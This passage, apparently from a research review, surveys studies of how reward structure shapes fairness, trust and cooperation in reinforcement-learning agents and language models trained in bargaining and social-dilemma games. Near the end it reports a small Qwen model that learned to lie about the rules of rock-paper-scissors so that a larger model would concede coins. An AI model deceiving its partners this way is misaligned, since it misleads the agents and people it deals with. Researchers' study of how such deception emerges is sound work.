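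People who train an AI may also behave differently because they know they are training it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) asked volunteers to accept or reject splits of $10 and told them that each offer came from either a person or an AI. In the first experiment, 110 participants were told that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 controls were told nothing about training. The participants who knew about the training rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the controls did.

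Participants may have done this to increase their own future earnings, so a second experiment with more than 300 people added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the controls. However, refusing a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round. Participants also did not know how the AI would use their choices, and the experiments did not test how an AI trained on those choices behaves.

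A selfish proposer trained on these refusals would probably learn to offer more than one trained on ordinary play. But its offers would be adapted to people who were trying to change its behavior, and if its training continued after release, it could learn that most people accept less. An agent trained to imitate responders would copy the refusals.

### Refusal in self-play between neural networks

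Neural networks can learn to refuse unfair splits without human trainers. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained one network to make offers and another to accept or reject them. In a simple version, the agents could propose only a 50:50 or a 90:10 split, and the total grew by 30% each round. They learned to wait almost until the deadline at round 20, and by the final round one player offered the equal split 53% of the time.

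In the full version, the networks divided several issues at once, any split was possible, and the total shrank by 5% each round. At first the accepting network accepted whatever it was offered, and the offering network earned more. After about 1,600 training epochs, the accepting network began refusing offers until negotiations failed, and both networks' rewards fell to −1. The offering network then made fairer offers. Chang calls the refusals a non-credible threat, one that a perfectly rational player would not carry out because doing so hurts that player too.

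The threat worked because the offering network was still learning, so a refusal that loses money in one negotiation can change the offers in the next thousand. If the experimenter froze the offering network, holding out to the deadline would only lose money. Self-play is therefore a kind of repeated game, even if each negotiation is separate and neither network remembers the last one, because earlier negotiations shape the networks' weights. An experimenter who trains on single rounds to remove the incentive to build a reputation would also have to deal with this effect, for instance by using a large pool of partners.

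### Adding fairness to the reward

A designer can also reward equality directly. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, did this with the same three offers and fixed roles. Each agent had one Q-table for money and another for fairness, which paid a bonus whenever both players earned the same amount. The agent chose its actions by a weighted sum:

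combined estimate = (1 − ω) × money estimate + ω × fairness estimate

At ω = 0, the agents cared only about money, and about 85% of offers were equal. That share rose to nearly 100% as ω and the bonus increased. With a bonus of 0.2, most responders insisted on at least 0.5 when ω was 0.2. At ω = 0.5, more of them had a minimum of 0.3, which the researchers describe as forgiving. At ω = 0.8, a minimum of 0.5 was again more common.

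A rough calculation explains most of this. If a proposer makes a rare offer of 0.3, accepting it gives the responder 0.3 in money, weighted by 1 − ω. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which earns the equality bonus of 0.2, weighted by ω. At ω = 0.5, the responder's reward is 0.15 for accepting and 0.10 for refusing. At ω = 0.8, it is 0.06 for accepting and 0.16 for refusing. At ω = 0.2, accepting gives a higher reward in the current round, but the proposer still has a selfish reason to make low offers, so refusing them can raise later offers. Once the proposer has its own reason to split equally, the responder no longer needs to refuse low offers to raise later ones.

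At ω = 1, the agents were rewarded only for equality, and responders chose all three minimums about equally often. Even a minimum of 0.8, which blocked the proposer's usual offer of 0.5, did not lower their reward, because a failed deal left both players equal with no money. If the agents were rewarded for the group's total instead, a failed deal would be the worst possible result.

### Is selfish reward enough?

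Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that fairness and trust emerge naturally when learners value experience and the long term, without outside factors such as reputation. The simulations show that an agent can learn to split equally even when its reward includes no term for the other player. But fairness also depended on several features of the training game, at least one of which was essential.

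The responder has a reason to refuse a low offer because it will play the same partner again. The simulated agents never changed partners, and the equal split disappeared when γ was low. Human behaviour is at least consistent with this. The review cites an experiment in which experienced players trusted much less in repeated trust games of known length than in games that could always continue.

How roles were assigned seems to have made little difference. In *Decoding fairness*, fixed and randomly assigned roles produced much the same outcome, and the trust study found no difference between alternating and random roles. Each agent kept separate tables for its two roles, so what it learned from receiving low offers as a responder could not directly change the offers it made as a proposer.

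The information available to the agents mattered much more. In *Decoding fairness*, the proposer could see the responder's last minimum acceptable offer, even after a deal had gone through. Investors in the trust study had a similar advantage, because trustees chose between repayment and betrayal in every round, even when no investment was made. An investor could therefore keep its money, see that the trustee would have repaid, and start investing again. In an ordinary trust game, an investor that keeps its money doesn't learn what the trustee would have done.

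Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which the proposer could see only its own previous offer. When both agents were rewarded only with money, they settled on the low offer rather than a fair one. The likely reason is that the proposer could no longer tell whether its last offer had been refused, so a refusal could not prompt it to offer more in the next round. Because the reward and the repeated play were unchanged, this is the strongest evidence against the claim that selfish reward is enough to produce fairness.

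The same experiment also produced equal offers by changing the responder's reward. When the researchers gave the responder a strong enough fairness bonus, nearly all offers became equal, even though the proposer remained selfish and still saw only its own last offer.

The small set of choices and the random start also favour fairness. Before the responder has learned anything, its minimum is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. An offer of 0.3 succeeds a third of the time and earns the proposer 0.23 on average. An offer of 0.5 succeeds two thirds of the time and earns 0.33, while an offer of 0.8 always succeeds and earns 0.2. The equal split is therefore the most profitable offer from the outset. It would keep this advantage with a finer set of choices if the starting minimums were spread evenly from 0 to 1, because an offer of s would then earn s × (1 − s) on average, which is highest at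 one half. If the responder started out accepting everything, the proposer would instead learn to make low offers.

A finer set of offers could still change the split that the agents settle on. A responder with γ at 0.9 gains nothing by refusing 0.45 in the hope of 0.5, so a proposer might be able to offer somewhat less than an equal split. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the coarse choices as a limitation. The review describes another study, on a two-dimensional grid of players, in which agents raised, lowered or kept their current offers and minimums instead of choosing from three fixed values. Patient agents that valued experience again became fairer, and Q-learning produced more fairness than imitating successful neighbours. The basic effect therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on having three options.

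The theory is still largely untested as an explanation of human fairness. The review acknowledges that behavioural experiments have not directly confirmed the theory's core principles and that other models of learning may reproduce the same patterns.

### A best reply or a disposition

The trained agents' fairness looks like a best reply to a particular partner. In *Decoding fairness*, proposers cut their offers when the responder's minimum acceptable offer fell to 0.3. In the trust study, investors stopped investing after a betrayal. Proposers facing a simulated person offered less when that person was easier to satisfy.

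Zheng and colleagues placed 50 agents in a ring, where each played the trust game with its two neighbours. The agents both invested and repaid about 70% of the time, but an agent that trusted one neighbour did not necessarily trust the other. The agents seem to have learned to trust each neighbour separately, so they would have had to build trust with a stranger from the beginning.

The Q-learning and Thompson sampling agents could not have learned a disposition, which has to persist in games the agent did not train on. A Q-table has a row for each situation in the training game and a column for each action. It has no row for a dictator game and no way to treat a new game as similar to an old one. The Thompson sampling agents are simpler still. Each keeps only a success count and a failure count for every amount it can send. Their failure to show a disposition is therefore weak evidence of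 what the same reward would do to an agent that can generalise. Chang's neural networks could in principle carry habits into new situations, but Chang tested them only on bargaining.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the three reward structures, because none of them varies the weight on the other player's money. With individual reward throughout, selfish proposers settled on offers from 30% to 60%, depending on their patience, what they could observe and whom they faced. A difference of ten percentage points between agents trained under shared and zero-sum reward would therefore be weak evidence that reward structure matters, unless the experimenter had kept all of these factors the same.

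## Neural agents trained in cooperative, mixed and competitive worlds

Unlike a Q-table, a neural network can apply what it has learned to situations it has not encountered. From 2017 onwards, researchers trained neural networks in small video games to find out when they cooperate, and some varied the reward structure. Most of the games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The experiments are technically dated, and the networks in the earliest one had only two hidden layers of 32 units. But like the Q-learners, the agents started without any previously learned behaviour.

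### How the world changes selfish agents

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, rewarded each agent individually throughout and varied the environment. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid for 1 point each. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out, then trained each pair for 40 million steps.

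Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. The effect of scarcity may be because two players can pick nearly every apple when there are few, so an apple for one is lost to the other. The game is then close to zero-sum, even though agents are rewarded individually. Agents trained under the same reward structure can therefore have faced very different amounts of competition.

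A second game, Wolfpack, has the opposite tendency. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward. The agents hunted together more often when the reward for a joint capture was higher and when the reward distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

The Q-learners that divided money settled on equal splits when they were patient. In Gathering, patience made agents more aggressive, because removing a rival takes time now and only brings extra apples later. Larger networks were also more aggressive in Gathering, but in Wolfpack they hunted alone less often. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. Patience and capacity seem to help agents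 learn behavior whose rewards are delayed or hard to obtain, whether or not it is cooperative. Anyone comparing reward structures would have to check that the less cooperative agent isn't simply the more capable one.

Leibo and colleagues also had peaceful agents trained in rich worlds and aggressive agents trained in poor ones play each other, without further training, across the full range of worlds. Most of the worlds that turned out to be social dilemmas had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, where aggression earns a player more whatever the other does, but two aggressive players do worse than two peaceful ones. The payoffs could take that form only if the two kinds of agent kept behaving differently outside the worlds they were trained in. Their learned behavior therefore persisted to some extent, though the map, apples and beam were the same in every world.

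### Dividing goods under individual and shared reward

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) changed the reward and used a game much closer to the ultimatum game. Two networks divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each network has a private value, from 0 to 10, for each type of item. They take turns proposing divisions, and either can end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reach the last turn without a deal, both get nothing.

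With a fixed limit of ten turns, the agent that went first had an advantage. It could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept or get nothing, as in the ultimatum game with a selfish responder. The researchers removed this advantage by drawing the limit at random between 4 and 10 turns, so that an agent that waited risked ending with no deal.

Under individual reward, agents who could see each other's proposals learned to compromise. Each got more than half of the value it would have had from the whole pool, and the two proportions were roughly equal. In one negotiation over five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, the second agent finally asked for four peppers and one cherry. That share was worth 35 to the second agent and the rest was worth 37 to the first, for a combined value of 72 out of a possible 77. Like the Q-learners, the agents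 did not need a reward term for the other player.

Shared reward, which Cao and colleagues call prosocial, made the biggest difference when the agents could not see proposals and could only send each other strings of arbitrary symbols. Pairs under shared reward obtained 99% of the best combined value. Pairs under individual reward obtained 75%, about the same as when they could not communicate. In these pairs, one agent tended to take everything, and which one did so varied at random. When agents could both see proposals and send symbols, the gap was smaller, at 92% against 87%.

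The researchers trained a separate classifier to infer the second agent's private values from the symbols in each pair's messages. It succeeded 81% of the time for shared-reward pairs, against 20% by chance, but only 25% of the time for individual-reward pairs. Shared reward made it worthwhile for agents to send honest information and to rely on it, which is one ordinary sense of trust.

Shared reward did not necessarily make the divisions fair. The combined value is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it more, even if that means one agent gets everything. When players value money equally, as in the ultimatum game, shared reward does not favour any particular split. Here, the agents' private values determine which split is most efficient, but that split may be unfair. Cao and colleagues score shared-reward pairs by their combined value, which does not measure how evenly the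 two agents benefit.

They then trained one agent against a community of ten, some with individual and some with shared reward. A selfish agent that moved first obtained 82% of the most it could gain from the community's five prosocial partners when they were anonymous and the agents could communicate only through proposals. When partners carried name tags, it learned which ones it could exploit and obtained 100%. The other agent's gain counted fully towards the prosocial partners' own reward, so they often lost little or nothing by conceding, and their concessions weren't necessarily generous. Their reward function stayed the same throughout, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have conceded as much once conceding no longer benefited them.

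### One prosocial agent and a selfish partner

An agent's reward can also change the behaviour of a partner whose own reward stays the same. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied this in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, using a game where two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage. Foraging always gives a reward of 1. Hunting gives each player 2 if both hunt, but a player who hunts alone gets hurt.

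Suppose hunting alone costs 2, and let p be the probability an agent gives to its partner hunting. A selfish agent hunts if

2p − 2(1 − p) > 1

which requires p to be above 0.75. Now reward the agent with the average of both players' payoffs, which is shared reward divided by two. If one player hunts and the other forages, the average is −0.5, so the agent hunts if

2p − 0.5(1 − p) > −0.5p + (1 − p)

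and p only has to be above 0.375. Selfish pairs that begin with moderate doubts about each other drift towards foraging, because every failure to hunt confirms the partner's doubts. A prosocial agent keeps hunting through more doubt, and its partner may come to expect it.

In simulations of the two-player Stag Hunt, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The selfish partner's own reward was unchanged, but it learned to trust and hunt because the other agent had become reliable. Hunting together is also the best result for each player, so the only obstacle is the fear that the other won't hunt. An investor in a trust game has a similar fear, but nothing in a Stag Hunt corresponds to the trustee's temptation to keep the money. The results are therefore relevant to whether investors send money, but have little bearing on whether trustees repay it.

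The effect also weakened in larger groups. With five players in a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre could bring the whole group to hunt. When everyone played with everyone, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort among five players set the result for all, the group coordinated badly even when every player was prosocial.

Peysakhovich and Lerer repeated the comparison in small video games and found that the results again depended on the details of the game. In a game about waiting for plants to ripen, one prosocial agent was enough to help. A prosocial agent helped little in a version of the Stag Hunt where the stag chases the nearest player. During early exploration, the player being chased usually touched the stag alone, got hurt, and learned to stay away before discovering that two players could catch the stag. Even a prosocial agent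 learned to avoid it. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma.

### Rewarding equality instead of the total

Shared reward has another weakness when several agents learn at once. An idle agent receives the same reward as the partner who did the work, so it may learn to stay idle, and the problem grows with the number of agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, cite this as one reason not to reward agents with the group's total. They used Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula instead. Because players in a video game earn points at different moments, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

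Five agents played each of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and everybody can eat the apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are left nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In both games a player can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. Agents with ordinary individual reward failed to cooperate in either game.

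A dislike of being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues loosely compare to guilt, worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned while the others ate. A dislike of being behind, or envy, did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped slightly and envy helped a great deal, because envious agents fined those who picked too much. One envious agent among five was enough to get this benefit, although the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines.

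The agents that disliked being behind protected a common resource. In a single ultimatum game, the same dislike would lead them to refuse low offers. The guilty agents were easy to exploit, and guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it. A designer who wanted "fair" agents would get different behavior from each half of the formula, and the better half would depend on the game.

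The formula also helped by giving agents immediate feedback, which has little to do with fairness. Overpicking does its damage much later, and learners find it hard to connect an action with a distant result, but a penalty for being ahead or behind arrives at once. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. The best results came with a weight of 5 on being behind and 0.05 on being ahead, far from the human averages that Nunnari and Pozzi found. The weights aren't strictly comparable, because the fading totals change their scale, but the gap is a reason not to treat these agents as models of human fairness.

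Hughes and colleagues also built three games modelled on the dictator game. In the first, all the apples start in the left player's room, and that player can press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other room. In the second, the richer player can press a button to give its partner extra apples without losing anything itself. In the third, the poorer player can press a button to destroy the richer player's remaining apples. Selfish agents never pressed any of the buttons. Guilty agents pressed the first two significantly more often, even when this could only reduce their own points, and envious agents destroyed the richer player's apples.

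Of these studies, this comes closest to a dictator game, and the results follow the reward closely. But the agents still had the inequity-averse reward. Hughes and colleagues do not report moving trained agents from Cleanup or Harvest into the dictator-style games, which would have shown whether guilt learned in one game carried over to another.

Their agents also had to see every player's recent rewards at every step, which is seldom possible outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that must cooperate without observing each other's rewards. Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Q-learners a bonus for equal outcomes. Both approaches write a social preference into the reward. Whether agents keep that preference after the designer removes it from the reward is a separate question.

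### Social value orientation

Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, puts shared, individual and zero-sum reward on one scale. It describes how a person weighs their own payoff against another person's. Psychologists often express it as an angle on a graph with the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The angle gives the direction in which the person would most like to move. At 0° they care only about their own payoff, at 45° they value both equally, at 90° they care only about the other's, and at −45° they want to be as far ahead as possible. The tangent of the angle is the weight w on the other's payoff, so 45° is shared reward, 0° is individual reward and −45° is zero-sum reward.

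Another way to turn the angle into a reward is to set a target angle and penalise the agent when the actual division of rewards departs from it. If an agent earns 6 and its partner earns 2, the angle is about 18°, well short of a 45° target. If both earn 4, the angle is exactly 45°. The total is 8 in both cases, so shared reward would be the same. An agent with a 45° target is therefore closer to one that dislikes inequality than to one that maximises the total, although both kinds of agent might be called prosocial.

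McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with different social value orientations together in two social dilemmas. The agents behaved in varied ways, consistent with psychological theory, and learned policies that performed and generalised better than those of agents from uniform populations. A follow-up by Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended this to games with other incentives. Agents trained to respond to the varied population learned to adapt to their current partner, which in some situations helped them with new partners.

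This is another reason to give agents under all three reward structures the same varied set of partners. If each agent met only partners with the same reward structure, the lack of variety might account for some of the apparent effect of shared or zero-sum reward.

### Selfish tests after training with shared rewards

In most of these experiments, researchers test the agents with the same reward used in training. But Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents in episodes where they shared varying amounts of reward, then tested them without further training in the original game, where rewards were purely individual. Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to testing whether a tendency persists after the reward that produced it is removed.

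At the start of each training episode, the program divides the players into groups at random. A player alone in its group has individual reward. For each player in a larger group, the program draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for the player itself and for every other member, then scales these weights to add up to 1. If a player draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for its only partner, its reward is 75% its own result and 25% the partner's, so w is one third. With the draws reversed, w would be 3. The program draws the partner's weights separately, so a player may put a large weight on its partner's result and receive a small one in return.

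The players don't see these weights exactly. Each receives a noisy reading of every weight and is told the size of the noise, and both differ from player to player. One agent may know that the other is a friend while the other is unsure. Baker reasoned that an agent who can't tell whether the other player is a friend has to watch what that player does and respond to it. Economists already had a similar result for people with fixed payoffs. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that selfish players may cooperate for much of a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length if each is unsure what the other wants.

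The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other loses 2. During training, each round had a 10% chance of being the last. In the test, the agents played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be, with no shared reward and no noise in their observations. Baker averaged the results over ten independent training runs.

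Agents trained only with individual reward ended up always defecting against each other. Those trained with random, uncertain reward sharing learned to cooperate, and did so sooner when the possible noise was greater. They defected much more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation depended on how the other player behaved.

Baker then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. When both players received identical readings with identical noise, they went back to constant defection. When their readings differed but were equally noisy, they cooperated but punished less, and often kept cooperating with a program that always defected. Reciprocity was also much less stable unless each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced during training by an earlier version of itself.

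He also varied how evenly the members of a group shared their rewards. With equal sharing and no uncertainty, reciprocity never appeared. That condition is the closest in the study to ordinary shared reward, although players were still sometimes alone. The result fits the theoretical prediction that a trustee in the trust game never learns under shared reward that betrayal has consequences. If shared reward trains an agent to respond to betrayal at all, it seems to do so only when the agent is unsure whether its partners are loyal.

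Baker used three-player versions of the game to test for reputation. Two agents played in each round while the third watched. In one test, the trained agent only watched until the last round, then played a program it had seen but never played. It defected more often against the program that had always defected than against the one that had always cooperated. Agents trained with individual reward, or with reward sharing but no uncertainty, did not learn this. In a harder test, an agent first cooperated repeatedly with one partner, watched that partner play against a constant defector, and then played both. It cooperated more with its old partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from reliably.

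In other games the agents formed teams, which is not always fair. Baker's game Oasis has three agents and only enough food for two. When trained with individual reward, the three agents died about equally often. When trained with uncertain sharing, they died less often and scored better on average, but in some conditions two agents excluded the third, which suffered up to 90% of the deaths. An experimenter who measured only how well two partners treated each other would have called these agents cooperative.

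The prisoner's dilemma results may be only limited evidence of a lasting disposition. Differences in training did lead the agents to behave differently under the same selfish reward, but the selfish game was not new to them. Two players can only be grouped together or apart, and the program chose between these options with equal probability. Each agent therefore had individual reward in about half of the training episodes, though its readings usually left some doubt about this. The test also used the same moves and payoffs as the training game.

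Reciprocity was profitable in the test as well. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, the game lasts 10 rounds on average, so mutual cooperation earns 2 × 10 = 20. Defecting against a partner who never forgives earns 4 once and then nothing, so a purely selfish agent that expects reciprocity should cooperate. Most likely, the varied rewards helped the agents discover a good arrangement that selfish learners miss, and the arrangement then sustained itself. That is a lasting effect of the training rewards, but it isn't evidence of goodwill. A single dictator game after training would have been a much better test of goodwill.

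Baker's agents also met every kind of reward throughout training, rather than a long period of shared reward followed by a long period of individual reward, so the experiment doesn't show how fast the second would undo the effects of the first. In the experiments he describes in full, the weights on other players were never negative. In a closing remark, he reports that later trials with negative weights produced reputation much more reliably, but he gives no figures. If that result is right, some exposure to hostile partners may make agents better at trusting selectively. None of these studies examines how agents share after training under fully zero-sum reward, although Go and StarCraft programs have trained under such rewards for years.

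### Unfamiliar partners and human judges

A separate line of work tests agents with partners they didn't train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games for such tests. Researchers first train a population of agents in a game, then put some of them into the same game with unfamiliar trained bots and measure how well the agents do without any more learning. Agents trained in Cleanup, for example, might be placed with bots that never clean, or with bots that clean only when others do.

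This test catches agents that have learned to cooperate only with copies of themselves. It would also have been a useful check on the Q-learners that trusted one neighbour and not the other. But it keeps the map, actions and scoring of the training game. An agent that cleans for strangers in Cleanup does so without depending on particular partners, but it may still have no tendency to divide money evenly or return an investment. To test for that, researchers would need to put the same agent in a different game, with observations and actions its network can handle. Small networks that see a grid and move around it can't process even a two-line question about splitting $10, so someone would have to rebuild the ultimatum and trust games inside the grid, much as Hughes and colleagues did with the dictator game.

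In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 501 participants played a game called Coins with agents trained under different social value orientations. Either player can pick up any coin, but a player loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Participants rated how warm and how competent each agent seemed. These ratings predicted their preferences among the agents better than the scores alone did.

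In a further experiment, participants finished a round and then chose whether to play the next one with the same agent or alone. Their impressions of the agent again predicted this choice better than its performance did. The choice partly resembles the investor's, since playing with the agent again gives it another chance to take the participant's coins. But here people are the ones doing the trusting, and their trust comes from playing the game the agents were trained on.

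## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in games

A language model can play any game that can be described in words, so researchers can train it in one game and test it in another. But it starts with habits learned from text, which training in a game may strengthen or weaken. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to those habits when models are trained to earn money in social dilemmas. It tests individual reward, shared reward, and a learning rule that teaches reciprocity.

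### Group-relative training for two players

Their basic method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models on mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

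Games make this comparison harder because two runs of a conversation soon diverge, and the model then faces different questions in each. Piche and colleagues played each game several times from the same random seed, so that the players received the same hands or item values every time. A move's advantage is the player's discounted reward from that turn onwards, minus the average for the same turn in the other runs. Subtracting this average cancels out the effect of the hands or item values, which are the same in every run. Suppose a player earns 200, 300, 300 and 400 in four runs. In the best run the player earns 400 and the other three runs average about 267, so the first move has an advantage of about +133. In the worst run the player earns 200 and the other three average about 333, so the first move has an advantage of about −133.

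In training, the same model plays both sides of all three games, which last ten rounds each. One is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The models' training text probably included descriptions of this game, so the researchers left out its name and called the moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Both players send a message and then claim coins at the same time. After each round, they see each other's hands and claims, so each can find out whether the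 other lied.

Neither splitting game requires an agreement. If the claims add up to more than is available, the players share in proportion to what they claimed:

coins received = 10 × own claim / (the larger of 10 and the sum of both claims)

If both players claim all ten coins, each gets five. Those coins are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for a total of 55, or an average of 27.5 per player. If the player who values the coins more takes all ten, the total is 100, or an average of 50. Each player can expect to be the one who values the coins more equally often, so both would earn nearly twice as much over many rounds if they always left the coins to whoever valued them more.

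A player gains little by being greedy. If the player with the losing hand claims everything, it gains 5 and its partner loses 50. For an agent that puts weight w on its partner's money, this is worth doing in a single round only if 5 − 50w is positive, which means w is below 0.1. We therefore can't use the game to distinguish an agent that cares slightly about its partner from one with fully shared reward. Efficient play also gives everything to one player in each round, so it is fair only over many rounds. It is weak evidence of how the same agent would split money that is worth the same to both players.

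### How individual reward led to greed

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Under individual reward, every model ended at the greedy payoff in every game, which is 1 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models began above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy payoff before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models began with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore the only game in which every model family lost cooperation it started with. In the splitting games, training probably taught Llama and Gemma to claim items effectively more than it removed any habit of sharing.

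In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Their honesty is not evidence of trustworthiness, because an agent gains no reward by lying to a partner who will claim everything anyway, and so has no reason to start.

The patient Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues were also trained on individual reward, but they learned to trust and repay because investors stopped investing after being betrayed. A greedy player in Trust-and-Split doesn't lose its partner this way. If it stops claiming coins with a losing hand, it gives up 5 in that round and gains nothing unless its partner responds by doing the same. Once both copies are greedy, they seldom play the sequence of moves that would reward them for changing, which may be why the models never recovered.

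### Shared reward and reciprocity

The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 per round with each other, almost the maximum of 50. When they played agents trained under individual reward, they earned only 17.5 while their partners earned 50.6.

The greedy agents gained almost nothing from this, since 50.6 is only 0.7 more than two cooperative agents earn together. The cooperative agents lost 32.4. They had learned to leave coins to a partner with a better hand, but not to stop when the partner never did the same. As the theory of repeated trust games predicts, shared reward had given them no reason to punish. They remained generous with an unfamiliar partner, but only in the game they had trained on.

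To produce agents that cooperate without being exploited, Piche and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm called Advantage Alignment. It leaves each player's reward individual but changes how the agent learns from it. An ordinary update reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, in which the partner's advantage from the action is multiplied by the agent's own recent advantages:

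credit = own advantage + w × partner's advantage

w = β × γ × (own earlier advantages, with older ones discounted)

When the agent has recently done better than average, w is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. When it has done worse, w is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. With the settings for Trust-and-Split (β = 2, γ = 0.96, and rewards divided by 100), a 30-point advantage in the previous round makes w about 0.55, and a 30-point disadvantage makes it about −0.55.

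The partner's welfare therefore affects learning even though it is not part of the reward, so a description of the reward structure alone would omit this effect. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished agent does not need them.

Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 per round with each other in Trust-and-Split, but two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If agents in those two runs earned 27.5, those in the other six averaged about 46. Against greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents lost little, earning 26.2 to their partners' 30.0. They also took advantage of the unconditionally generous agents, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1. Their behaviour is better described as reciprocity than goodwill, since they took more from partners who would not retaliate.

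The method is also fragile. It worked on a Qwen model, but with the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, another open model, broke down and produced malformed text. In Split No-Comm, even the Qwen agents became greedy unless they sometimes trained against earlier versions of themselves.

### Learning to exploit a larger model

In another experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained with individual reward against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 17 times as many parameters. The larger model did not learn during the experiment and ran at its low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to earn more at the larger model's expense.

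It sometimes did this by lying about the rules. When it had scissors and the larger model had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the larger model should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims. An agent trained against GPT-5 nano, also at a low reasoning setting, learned to exploit it after about 150 steps, although the researchers ran that experiment only once. A model that reasons for longer might detect the lie.

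When the partner was a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, a new agent with the same individual reward learned to cooperate. It could not profit from greed because its partner retaliated. The same reward therefore produced greedy but honest play between copies of the same agent, deception against a compliant model, and cooperation with a partner that reciprocated.

### One negotiation under three reward structures

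*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses all three reward structures in one game, including zero-sum reward, which Piche and colleagues did not use in training. In the game, Deal or No Deal, two players discuss how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls, then submit private proposals. Each player has its own values for the items and can earn at most 10 points. If the proposals don't match, both get nothing. Each agent's reward is its own points plus w times the other player's points, where w is 1 (cooperative), 0 (self-interested) or −1 (zero-sum).

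Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, through filtered imitation. In each of up to ten iterations, they had the model play 500 games against itself, then trained it to imitate the dialogues that earned more than average. By the end, the average score was 5.8 under individual reward and 12.1 under shared reward.

Near the end of training, a deal might be worth 9 points to one player and 4 to the other. Under individual reward, the filter keeps the dialogue from the side of the player who got 9 and discards the other side, so the model does not learn to imitate the concession. Under shared reward, both players score 13, so the model learns from both sides, including the player who conceded.

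Few games produced a positive score under the zero-sum reward, so the researchers changed the filter to also keep games that scored zero if the players reached an agreement. Under this reward, an agreement scores zero only when both players get the same number of points. The supposedly competitive model was therefore also trained on equal deals, which earned no more reward than a failed negotiation. If this model later offered equal splits, the cause might be the filter rather than the competition.

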